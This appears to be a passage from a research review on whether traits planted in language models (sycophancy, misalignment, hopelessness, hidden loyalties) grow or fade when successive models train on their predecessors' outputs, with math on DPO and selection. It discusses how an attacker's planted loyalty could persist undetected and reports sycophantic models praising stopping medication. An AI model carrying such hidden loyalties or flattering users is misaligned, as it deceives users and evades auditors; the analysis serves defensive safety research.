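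Growth was rare and occurred under unexpected conditions. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each successor on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples its score fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Sharpening can't easily explain this, because it should favour whichever trait starts out stronger, and 26 examples should plant a trait at least as firmly as 24. Chance is the more likely explanation, because 30 or 40 answers are such a small sample that one unusual batch can shift the trait's score in all later generations.

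Hopelessness behaved even more erratically. The original Qwen3-4B scored about 2 on this trait and the original Llama-3.3-70B about 4.5. Some chains climbed to between 83 and 99 or more, while chains with nearly the same number of seed examples dropped back to the starting level. Results from the search for seed strengths partly explain this. In one set of runs, 14 examples took the seed model past a score of 5, 16 past 40, and 18 past 80. The Beta-binomial learner, by contrast, moves gradually as evidence comes in. When a model learns this abruptly, a small difference in how much of the trait a batch contains near the threshold determines whether the successor barely has the trait or shows it strongly.

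A second possibility is that some of this growth just completes the seed model's unfinished training. A seed model trained on 16 examples is only partly trained, and a successor trained on 40 answers gets more training, even if those answers are weaker. But then 1,000 answers should produce more growth than 40, and Roe and colleagues found that scaling up the data didn't increase growth.

### Repeating the runs that grew

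Growth in a single chain could be a fluke, so the researchers repeated four of the SFT runs in which the trait had grown, ten times each with new random seeds. When they reused the original seed model, the "lucky" trait grew in none of its ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five of its ten. When they also retrained the seed model, neither trait grew in any repeat.

The full set of replications covers more configurations and shows how much the traits differ:

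| Trait and setup | Grew, with the original seed model | Grew, with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss, falling learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
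| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked these runs for their growth. Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes. Without it, the success rate with the original seed model is 7 in 110, or about 6%. So the original growth was largely luck for most traits, but for hopelessness, something about the particular seed models made growth likely.

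The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained seed model often never acquired hopelessness or sycophancy, because the amount of data needed to plant these traits is so finely balanced. In those cases there was no trait to grow. The one success in 170 is therefore some evidence of how hard it is to plant these traits with a bare minimum of examples, but much weaker evidence of what happens to a properly planted trait. An attacker would check that the planting had worked before releasing the data.

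### Training on documents

Developers pretrain on documents rather than on chat answers, so Roe and colleagues built a second version of the loop for what they call *synthetic document finetuning*. The model received a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager who wins a science competition, and continued it freely. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the resulting documents. The researchers tested three traits that still make sense outside a conversation (bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA bear) on four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

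The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials, five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the clear cases of growth came when each generation trained on only 30 documents. With 50 documents, the same traits held or faded. These cases of growth were somewhat more robust than the ones in chat. When the researchers varied the batch size and learning rate, the trait faded in most variants but grew again in several.

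One document from the bliss runs ends with a request that readers share the text, which it calls "a seed". Such a request could conceivably help a trait spread on the open web, where people choose what to repost, but it cannot do so in the experiment because nobody chooses among the documents.

### Why continued DPO is different

In the SFT and document loops, each model imitates its predecessor. The continued DPO loop instead trains the model to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's. Roe and colleagues meant this to simulate a company that keeps updating an assistant on feedback from users who like the newest version best.

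They tested four traits on Qwen3-4B. The seed model trained on 100 pairs, each with a seed example as the chosen answer and the original model's own answer as the rejected one. Each later generation trained on 40 to 160 pairs. The bliss trait grew strongly and the lucky trait grew in most configurations, in some runs until the scores reached the maximum. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely at all. Changing the batch size and the penalty β affected how much the traits grew but seldom eliminated the growth, so it was far more robust than any result in the other two settings.

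The DPO formula helps to explain the growth. For one pair of answers, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −log σ(β × (*g*⁺ − *g*⁻))

Here *g*⁺ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the chosen answer is under the model than under the reference model, *g*⁻ is the same for the rejected answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The pressure on the model is proportional to σ(−β × (*g*⁺ − *g*⁻)), which starts at 0.5, when the model and its reference are identical, and falls as the gap between *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ grows. When β × (*g*⁺ − *g*⁻) reaches 3, the pressure is about a tenth of its starting value. Because the continued loop updates the reference every generation, each generation starts with the gap at zero and the pressure at full strength, no matter how far earlier generations have moved the model.

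Suppose the original model shows a trait in 2% of its answers and one round of training can double the odds. In a continued chain, the rate rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and 40% over the first five rounds and reaches 95% after ten. In a restarted chain, every model starts from 2% again, so the rate rises to 4% and stays there.

Roe and colleagues found much the same contrast. When each generation restarted from the original model, the scores for lucky and misanthropy stayed about the same. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large data set in each generation, and its scores stopped rising after the second generation. A larger update moves a restarted model further from the original, but the next model still starts from the original.

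How much protection does restarting give, then? Less than the experiment suggests, perhaps, because the argument assumes that a round of training can only go so far. With unlimited pairs and training that runs until the loss can fall no further, DPO has a definite end point. For a trait that an answer either shows or doesn't, it is

new odds = reference odds × (odds in chosen answers / odds in rejected answers)^(1/β)

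In the restarted loop, the original model is both the reference and the source of the rejected answers. If β is 0.1 and the predecessor's odds are twice the original's, the new odds would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the original's. Even with a restart, a trait would go from 4% in the predecessor to 95% in the next model. The experiments showed no such jump, presumably because each model made a single pass over at most a few hundred pairs, with a peak learning rate usually a fifteenth of that in the SFT runs. Restarting may not hold a trait steady if developers train much harder on each batch of preferences.

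In another variant, the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original model, and lucky still grew reliably. Growth should continue as long as the chosen answers contain more of the trait than the rejected ones, even by a margin too small for the judge to detect. Consistent with this, trait scores in the continued chains were close to the original model's in the early generations and rose later.

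Continuing from the predecessor's weights isn't enough by itself to produce the growth that Roe and colleagues saw under DPO. They also ran SFT this way and didn't get that growth, although hopelessness still grew in some chains, as it had with restarts. A continued version of document finetuning produced no significant growth. Liu and Han compared continued and restarted chains for general text quality. In StableLM-2-1.6B, with a separate random seed for every prompt, a continued chain had the same diversity and fluency as a restarted one after three generations and stayed level through the fifth.

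| | Restarted from the original model | Continued from the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Holds or fades, with rare growth | Much the same |
| Documents | Holds or fades; 12 of 270 trials grew | No significant growth |
| DPO | Holds, with one exception | Grows reliably |

Some continued training can amplify small changes in a model even without any rejected answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities for each token in the student's own text. When the student also served as the teacher, small random changes in those probabilities fed back into training and grew until the student broke down. A frozen copy of the base model was a stable teacher but a worse one, because it never improved. Using a running average of the student's recent weights as the teacher gave both stability and good results.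 In this method, changes feed back into training much sooner than in Roe and colleagues' SFT loop, where a model writes a whole data set before its successor trains on any of it.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) had earlier provided evidence that repeated DPO can strengthen a habit at a larger scale. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preference pairs in several rounds, each with fresh answers from the current model, and compared it with a model trained on all its pairs at once. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the first model was about as biased towards certain formats as the second was after training on 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias. However, a separate reward model, itself biased towards those formats, chose the preferred answers, so this was not a model reinforcing itself.

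Roe and colleagues call restarting from the original model the cleanest defence they have evidence for, but likely unrealistic, because a company that keeps doing so loses the improvements it has made since. A limit on total drift might be more practical. *HERD* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model new tasks without damaging its performance on old ones. The method measures how far the model has moved from both its previous checkpoint and the base model, and penalises it when either distance exceeds a budget. The penalty in continued DPO covers only the distance from the previous checkpoint. A cap on total drift might not stop a planted trait, however, because a narrow trait may need so little movement that it stays within the budget.

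### Growth at the expense of coherence

The outputs of many models whose traits grew also degraded. By its final generations, the lucky chain under SFT mostly produced strings of clover and sparkle emojis, which the judge scored near the maximum for luckiness. Hopeless Llama models repeated "I'm sorry" over and over, and hopeless Qwen models often echoed the prompt. In the document runs, the misaligned Qwen3-32B's responses stayed grammatical but became short, repetitive insults.

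Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since no company would deploy such a model. It also makes it less clear what grew. A string of clovers counts as lucky only because a judge looking for luck will find it there, and a model stuck on an apology doesn't obviously have a bleaker outlook than before. The original models almost never showed hopelessness, the trait that grew most dependably under SFT, so amplification of a tendency in the prior is a poor explanation for its growth. A self-reinforcing phrase is a better one. Reusing random numbers during sampling can also cause this, although Liu and Han did not examine these runs.

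It is also unclear whether growth damages the models. In Liu and Han's chains, three small models became incoherent even with a separate random seed for every prompt, and two of these were Qwen models with no planted trait. Within three generations, the two Qwen models were producing word lists and switching between languages. The perplexity of their text, a measure of how improbable it is according to another model, had risen to 2.6 times its starting value in one and 3.5 times in the other. If small models trained on small batches of their own text tend to break down anyway, this setup may cause both the growth and the incoherence. A company with larger models and better data could then get the growth without the breakdown.

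Sycophancy already comes close to that. In the SFT chains where it grew, the answers came to follow a template of praise but stayed fluent. They described stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils as brave, and never included advice against it.

Continued DPO partly avoids the trade-off. Coherence scores usually stayed high while the trait grew, and the models didn't settle on one stock answer. The researchers measured each model's *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text, and it rose along with the trait. It fell sharply in only three of the lucky runs, all with low β and large data sets, and those were the runs in which coherence collapsed. In the other runs, the damage was subtler. Sentences became very short by the fourth generation, and a bliss model consoled a panicking user with "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."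 Roe and colleagues doubt that any provider would deploy their most blissful models, even though the judge still rated them coherent.

One likely reason for the difference is that the DPO runs used a low learning rate and started from a seed model that barely showed the trait. At higher learning rates the traits still grew, but the models became quite incoherent.

### How far the results reach

Most generations in these experiments trained on a few dozen to a few hundred examples, whereas a company's post-training data can run to millions. Every prompt was a single message, so the experiments would have missed a trait that emerges only over a long conversation. The models came from two families, and the judge was a cheap model. The researchers say they would use more questions and a more powerful judge if they had the computing budget.

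The design deliberately exaggerated real conditions by using extreme seed examples and no human text to dilute the models' own output. Roe and colleagues had seen no growth in more realistic setups, and reasoned that if traits rarely grow under these conditions, they should grow even less under milder ones. This argument is reasonable for growth by imitation but weaker for whether a trait lasts. Leaving out human text makes traits last longer than they would in a real pipeline, but small samples make them fade sooner, and nobody knows which effect is larger at a company's scale. An earlier study found that political bias grew in GPT-2, an older and weaker model, so the rarity of growth may depend on the model and the trait.

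Roe and colleagues mention an attacker who implants a subtle trait in the hope that it grows in later models, and they call their work early evidence that this is unlikely to succeed. Their results support that for supervised finetuning. But a hidden loyalty doesn't have to grow if the seed model already favours the person the attacker chose. It only has to last, and the bliss trait lasted 20 generations without growing.

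Bliss, however, is very different from a hidden loyalty. It affects the answer to almost any question, so nearly every training example shows it. The closest of the seven traits to a loyalty is NVIDIA bear, a bias against one named company, but the experiment is least informative about this trait. The judge scored general caution in answers to questions about things like a lunch left in a hot car or a thirsty houseplant. Roe and colleagues chose this test because they considered bearishness about one company too narrow to plausibly survive many rounds of training. They may be right, but they did not test that assumption.

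Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a narrower and better hidden trait but studied only one generation. They trained Qwen-2.5 models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that direction. Their 7-billion-parameter model encouraged such acts in 69.5% of conversations that met this condition and in 1.5% of similar conversations about the politician that didn't. In a loop like Roe and colleagues', 40 conversations of the second kind would contain 0.6 examples of the loyalty on average, and requests for help with a landlord or a job interview would presumably contain fewer. Planting the loyalty took 60,237 conversations, many of them included to teach the model when to behave normally, whereas a simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples and sycophancy took 18.

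Based on those numbers, a concealed loyalty should disappear at the first restart unless the developer's prompts often trigger it. The main reason to doubt this is that some traits can pass through data that don't display them. For example, in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a planted liking for owls weakened over ten generations but didn't disappear.

Under continued training, a model's weights can carry a concealed loyalty that never appears in the data. Further rounds of DPO on ordinary prompts might leave that loyalty unchanged, accidentally erode it, or strengthen it if the chosen answers favour the principal even slightly. The traits in Roe and colleagues' chains grew from levels barely distinguishable by the judge from the original model's, so strengthening is hard to dismiss. A developer who found no loyalty in an early test would therefore have learned little about later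 versions of the model.

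## Why studies of political and social bias report growth

Roe and colleagues seldom saw a planted persona grow, but most studies that track political or gender bias through repeated training report that it gets stronger. The models in these studies had learned their biases from human text before the chain began, rather than having them planted, and the researchers measured how much training on model output changed those biases.

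Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, considered a company that retrains an image-tagging model on web data that includes the model's own earlier tags. They found that the loop stays stable if training is *calibrated*, meaning that each model shows about the same bias as its training data. Suppose 60% of the kitchen photos in the data are tagged "woman". If the model also tags 60% of kitchen photos that way, the next data set has the same skew. If it tags 70%, the skew can grow with each round. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot reported in 2024 that classifiers trained on synthetic data increasingly favour one label over successive generations.

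Bias did not always grow even then. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the photographs in two standard data sets with pictures that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made from the same captions. They trained some models to match images to text and others to write captions, then measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Some biases rose as the share of generated pictures increased, and others fell. The researchers suggest that the photographs may already have had much the same biases as the generated pictures, and that Stable Diffusion's blurry faces may have kept the new models from learning demographic features at all. The study covered only one round of training on generated pictures, so it can't rule out slow growth over many rounds. The 2024 text of *Bias Amplification*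 lists it among studies that observed amplification, although only some of its measures showed any.

### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tracked political bias through ten generations of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The number of neurons they report matches its smallest version, which has about 124 million parameters.

The chain started from 1,518 American political articles, a third each from outlets that the ratings company AllSides classes as left, centre and right. Finetuning GPT-2 on these articles produced generation 0. That model continued each 64-token block of the articles for another 64 tokens, which gave a synthetic data set as large as the original. Training the previous model further on its own output produced each later generation. A separate classifier labelled each output as left, centre or right. On human articles, its F1 score (which combines missed and false labels)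 was 0.92 out of 1.

The original GPT-2 already leaned right, producing right-leaning text 46.8% of the time when given balanced articles to continue. The share rose to 53.7% after finetuning on the human articles and peaked at 67.6% in generation 6. The average retention factor over those six generations was about 1.04.

The first of these rises is odd because only one-third of the human articles were right-leaning, so a learner that averages its prior with its data should have moved from 46.8% towards 33%. The decoding method may be partly responsible. In the main experiment GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, the strongest sharpening possible. If a right-leaning continuation is even slightly more likely than the alternatives, a model decoded this way produces it every time.

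The classifier may also have misclassified damaged text. It gave one NBC News article an over 99% chance of leaning left. The fourth-generation version repeatedly praised Donald Trump as "a man of action", and the classifier gave it an over 99% chance of leaning right. By generation 10 the article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of leaning right. The classifier was trained on intact journalism, so its score for such text means very little. The fourth-generation text is better evidence of a political shift, although it too was repetitive and attributed a Trump-style travel ban to Barack Obama.

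### Whether bias grows separately from model collapse

Wang and colleagues argue that bias growth and model collapse are separate processes. If so, a developer could prevent collapse and still end up with a more biased model.

They first tried to show this in a simulation without a language model. It began with a biased curve whose mean was 0.6 and 10,000 points from an unbiased curve whose mean was 0.5. They fitted a new curve to the points, giving more weight to those that the biased curve made likely. Each later generation took both its points and its weights from the latest curve. Over ten generations the curves moved towards 0.6 and narrowed, whereas without the weights they stayed where they were.

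A little algebra shows what the weights do. If a point's weight is simply the height of the latest curve there, then fitting gives

new curve ∝ (previous curve)²

This is the temperature formula with *T* = 0.5. The means of the first three fitted curves are 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591, and later means approach 0.6. So sharpening can increase a bias even when each generation has plenty of data, which supports the researchers' case. But a curve that keeps narrowing also loses variety, so the simulation doesn't show bias growing without collapse.

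Experiments that kept some human text in the training data give more direct evidence. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the quality of GPT-2's writing held up, and the right-leaning share in generation 10 was 41.9%, lower than at the start of the chain. Keeping all earlier data gave a share of 42.7%. In this setting, the measures that prevented collapse also stopped the growth in bias.

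Wang and colleagues still claim in their 2025 abstract that bias growth persists when collapse is mitigated. Their support comes from another chain, which started with articles from centrist outlets only. With 10% of those articles kept in every round, the text stayed coherent, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. This looks less like a model reinforcing itself given that the kept articles were all centrist. If a model perfectly reproduced the mix of its training data, and about 10% of that data were centrist human articles, its centrist share would rise from 72.9% to about 90% in ten generations. In the main chain, where a third of the kept articles leaned right, the same model's right-leaning share would fall from 53.7% to between 40% and 41%. Both predictions are within about two and a half points of the observed results, so the kept articles could account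 for nearly all of the movement in both chains.

The remaining evidence concerns individual neurons. Wang and colleagues compared 66 finetuned versions of GPT-2 and tested whether changes in the weights of each of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias or in text quality. They linked 3,243 neurons to bias and 1,033 to quality, with 389 in both groups, and took the limited overlap as a sign that bias and quality change through different mechanisms. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 363 neurons, close to the overlap they found. That counts against a strong common cause, but it would also be expected if many of the links were spurious. At the 5% threshold they used, about 460 neurons would pass each test by chance even if none were linked to bias or quality.

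They repeated the test with the neurons' activations and found 3,062 neurons linked to bias and 2 linked to quality. They regard this contrast as particularly strong evidence. But chance should produce about 460 links, far more than 2. This suggests that the tests on different neurons aren't independent and that the counts are hard to interpret. They didn't alter the neurons to see whether the bias changed.

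### Gender bias in model-written biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports a more informative set of chains, because it includes restarted training and a control with no synthetic text. The chains used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The biographies were not balanced by gender. In the test data, for example, about nine in ten nurses were women.

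Generation 0 trained on the human biographies. Each of the five later generations trained on biographies its predecessor wrote in one of two ways. In *seeded* generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it wrote only about half of the average text. In *few-shot* generation, the model read three human biographies and wrote a whole new one.

The main measure, the *equal-opportunity gap*, comes from a test in which the model reads a human biography and chooses between the person's true profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. If it recognises 90% of the male surgeons and 80% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons is 10 points. The overall figure is the root mean square, meaning that the researchers square the 28 gaps, average them and take the square root. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects,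 on which guessing scores about 25%. Each cell below gives the gap, followed by the MMLU score:

| Generation | Continued, seeded | Continued, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 16.4 / 41.5 | 12.6 / 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 16.4 / 40.7 | 11.3 / 38.2 |
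| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.2 / 39.8 | 12.4 / 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 19.7 / 39.4 | 12.6 / 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 17.9 / 39.1 | 18.9 / 37.3 | – |

The last column is the best evidence that synthetic text matters. All 20 entries for models trained on synthetic text show a wider gap than generation 0, while the gap narrowed in all four models that had further rounds on the human biographies instead. So more training on biographies doesn't widen the gap by itself.

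Other measures agree less well. SOFA, which compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped statements about different gender identities, rose in every generation of the continued seeded chain, from 0.509 to 1.020. With few-shot generation, it reached 0.791 in generation 3 and then fell to 0.714. Proskurina and colleagues give no SOFA scores for the human-only control, so some of the rise may come from repeated training on biographies of any kind. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one without the stereotype. In the continued seeded chain, that rate rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first successor but was 55.6% in the last, and neither continued chain showed a steady trend. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs, which would give a standard error of nearly 3 percentage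 points, so most of this movement could be noise.

The researchers also cite a growing difference in the probability the model assigns to men's and women's biographies. Over five rounds of training, the difference went from −0.093 to −0.106 in the continued chains. It also reached −0.103 in the human-only control, so synthetic text can explain only a small part of the change.

### Whether bias grows before ability fails

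Proskurina and colleagues propose the name "fairness collapse" for bias that grows before a model's general performance visibly declines, and suggest that it could serve as an early warning. The first successor in the continued seeded chain fits this pattern well. Its gap was 2.7 points wider and its SOFA score about a quarter higher, while its MMLU score had hardly changed.

Later generations fit less well. The gap stayed between 15 and 16 until generation 3, when MMLU had already fallen by more than 6 points. The largest increase, to 20.4, came in generation 4. In the continued few-shot chain, the gap peaked in generation 2, then shrank nearly to its starting value as MMLU fell to 24.6, about the level of guessing. Testing only the last generation would have shown almost no added bias, even though that model was the most damaged. A failing model can appear unbiased on this test because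 a model that ignores the biography does equally badly for men and women.

Repeatedly training a small model on two million tokens of biographies seems to make it forget other things, whether people or models wrote the biographies. After five rounds of training in total, the human-only model scored 34.6 on MMLU and the continued seeded model scored 33.8, so synthetic text isn't the main cause of the decline in ability either. The few-shot chain lost considerably more, scoring 26.9.

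The case that the change would go unnoticed rests largely on perplexity, which fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continued seeded chain. The researchers describe this as an improvement that hides the growing bias. But they measured perplexity on each generation's own training data, where a fall is poor evidence of a healthy model because model-written text can become easier to predict as it becomes more generic. In one of the GPT-2 examples, perplexity halved between generations 0 and 4 while the text degenerated into repetition, which is easy to predict.

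### What moved inside the gap

The overall gap can widen even if existing stereotypes didn't grow, because squaring removes the sign of each profession's gap, so random changes in both directions also raise the total. Proskurina and colleagues say that training reinforced existing associations rather than adding arbitrary noise, which can be checked against their figures for single professions.

The gap for nurses is the clearest evidence of amplification. The generation 0 model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and over the next five generations of the continued seeded chain the gap was 7, 8, 16, 25 and 43 points. But across all 28 professions, between generations 0 and 5, the gap widened in its original direction in 14, narrowed in 5, reversed in 8 and stayed at zero in one. Nurses and attorneys together account for about two-thirds of the net increase in the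 squared gaps. The researchers also list software engineers as an example of amplification, but that gap went from 5 points in women's favour to nearly 6 in men's.

The restarted chains show roughly how noisy the results are. With seeded generation, the gap for nurses in five successive models was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points. These models had the same starting weights and similar training data, so a single large value for one profession is weak evidence of growth. The steady climb in the continued chain is harder to dismiss, although it is also a single run. The results seem most likely to reflect real amplification in a few professions and general instability in many others.

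In the restarted seeded chain, most of the increase in the overall gap came in the first successor, where it rose from 13.2 to 17.5. By the fifth successor it was 17.9. Switching from human to model-written text may change the bias once, after which further copying makes little difference. In the restarted few-shot chain, however, the gap kept rising for a while, reaching 19.7 in generation 4, higher than it ever got in the continued few-shot chain. The researchers conclude that restarting partly mitigates the problem, but they give a comparison only for seeded generation.

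The starting point for the restarts is also unclear, because the paper names both the original Qwen model and the one already trained on human biographies. With few-shot generation, the first successor's likelihood differences are the same under both regimes in all 28 professions. This suggests that, at least with few-shot generation, the restarts began from the model trained on human biographies.

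### How familiar biases differ from planted personas

The disagreement with Roe and colleagues is partly about what counts as growth. They required a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The right-leaning share in GPT-2 rose by 13.9 points between generation 0 and its peak, and the largest increase in the equal-opportunity gap was 7.2 points, so neither would have qualified. This comparison is rough because a share of articles, a difference in accuracy and a judge's score aren't measured on the same scale. Still, a persona chain classified as holding could have drifted as much as the biases that other researchers describe as growing.

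Inherited weights don't fully explain the growth. Roe and colleagues found little growth when they continued supervised finetuning from the predecessor's weights, and the gender gap in Qwen widened even with restarts. Inheritance may matter for the SOFA score, which ended at 1.020 in the continued seeded chain and 0.656 in the restarted one. But with few-shot generation the final scores were nearly equal, at 0.714 and 0.726, so the effect depends on how the model writes its training data. The GPT-2 study offers no comparison because all its chains were continued.

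A bias already present in the base model is the most appealing explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the results. Restarting from such a model doesn't pull the bias towards zero, and sharpening can raise it further, as may have happened to the regular verbs in Guo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. The restarted Qwen chains, however, ended with wider gaps than either the original model (10.3) or the human-trained one (13.2), so something besides the base model's bias must have widened them. Sharpening could have done so, but its effect should be weak at the temperature of 0.9 that Proskurina and colleagues used. If amplification of existing biases were the main process, more than half of the professions should also have moved in their original direction.

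Nobody has tested the explanation directly. A direct test would follow a foreign trait and a familiar bias of equal strength through the same chain, and it would take little compute with GPT-2. An experimenter could finetune GPT-2 to favour an invented political party in about half its articles, then check whether that preference grows as fast as the rightward lean.

Model size also remains a possible explanation. The bias studies used models with about 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters, while Roe and colleagues' smallest model had 1 billion. The verb results show that a familiar tendency can grow in a larger model, but they concern a grammatical habit, which is very different from a political opinion.

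If the base model already recommends a famous company more often than its rivals, a hidden loyalty to that company could persist or grow in cases where a loyalty to an obscure official would fade.

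## Rewards and selection that favour the trait

Developers usually have the predecessor generate several answers to each prompt, have people or a model score them, and train the successor on only the best. If answers with a trait score slightly higher than answers without it, the trait can spread through a lineage even though every successor copies imperfectly and the base model never shows it.

### How a small advantage compounds

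The *selection ratio*, *w*, is how many times more likely the developer is to keep an output with the trait than one without it. Suppose a loyal model writes 1,000 answers, of which 10 favour its principal, and the developer keeps 30% of those 10 but only 10% of the other 990. The training set then contains 3 loyal answers and 99 others. The odds of the trait were 1 to 99 before selection and are 3 to 99 after it, so selection has multiplied the odds by *w*, here 3.

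This works from any starting rate. If the model shows the trait at rate *p*, the developer keeps answers with and without it in the proportion *wp* to 1 − *p*, so the new rate *p*′ satisfies

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If each successor copies its training set perfectly, *n* rounds multiply the trait's odds by *wⁿ*. A trait that starts at 1% reaches 71% after five rounds at *w* = 3, which multiply its odds by 243. It reaches 37% after ten rounds at *w* = 1.5, which multiply its odds by about 58.

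Copying usually loses some of the trait. If ρ now covers only the losses from copying, and the base model doesn't show the trait at all, one round of selection and training gives

*p*ₙ₊₁ = ρ × *w* × *p*ₙ / (1 + (*w* − 1) × *p*ₙ)

While the trait is rare, the denominator is close to 1, and each round multiplies the rate by about ρ*w*. A rare trait therefore grows only if ρ*w* is greater than 1. As it becomes common, selection has fewer outputs without the trait left to remove, and the rate settles at (ρ*w* − 1)/(*w* − 1). These are the results for a trait that starts at 1%:

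| *w* | ρ | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 7% | 37% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 4% | 16% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 25% |

In the last row each successor loses half the trait, and the trait still grows to 25 times its starting rate.

A trait can need only a very small advantage. Suppose a judge compares two answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the winner. For a rare trait, *w* is then twice the win rate of answers with the trait. Those answers have to win more than 55.6% of their comparisons at ρ = 0.9, and more than 50.5% at ρ = 0.99. An auditor would need about 40,000 comparisons to distinguish a 50.5% win rate from an even split with any confidence.

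If the developer keeps the best of *K* answers, *w* for a rare trait can't exceed *K*, because only one answer is kept per prompt even if answers with the trait always win. Selection also can't act on a trait that chance has already eliminated.

### Where repeated curation leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if the loop runs indefinitely. Their motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and the public data set JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A model that trains on JourneyDB therefore learns from users' choices without seeing the pictures they rejected.

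In their mathematical version, a model produces *K* outputs, and a chooser picks one with a probability proportional to *s* = *e*^*r*, where *r* is the output's reward. The next model trains only on the picks. The main result assumes that the rewards never change, that each model has unlimited data and learns the distribution of picks exactly, and that no human data enter after the start. The rewards must also have a ceiling, and the first model must sometimes produce outputs at or arbitrarily near it. Under those assumptions,

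next mean of *s* ≥ current mean of *s* + (1 − 1/*K*) × (current variance of *s*) / (maximum of *s*)

The proof is short for *K* = 2. If the two outputs have scores *a* and *b*, the chooser picks the one with score *a* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The expected score of the pick is then

(*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)²/(2(*a* + *b*))

The first term on the right is what a random pick would give, and the second is the gain from choosing, which is positive whenever the scores differ. The average of (*a* − *b*)² is twice the variance of the scores, and *a* + *b* is at most twice the maximum score, so the average gain is at least the variance divided by twice the maximum.

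The mean can't rise above the maximum, so the gains have a finite sum. The variances must then also have a finite sum, so they shrink towards zero. The mean also can't settle below the maximum, because the share of outputs near the maximum never falls, and as long as worse outputs remain alongside them, there is variance to produce another gain.

The variance can rise in some rounds. If the score depends only on whether an output has the trait, its variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of outputs with the trait. This rises until *p* reaches 50%, then falls, so a favoured trait grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If a developer sees little change in the first few generations, the trait may still be in the slow early phase.

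Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if the first model produces top-scoring outputs with more than zero probability, the final model produces only those outputs, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the first model. A trait that the reward ignores can therefore grow if it is more common among top-scoring outputs than among outputs overall, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking. Suppose a reward measures only helpfulness, and 1% of the first model's answers are loyal but 5% of its most helpful answers are. In the final model, 5% of answers are loyal, a fivefold increase.

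The researchers saw something similar in an experiment with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and a separate classifier's scores determined which 2,500 to keep for retraining. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator ended up making almost only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, the class shares still became steadily more unequal, even though this reward did not explicitly favour any class. This was presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. The pattern held over three independent runs.

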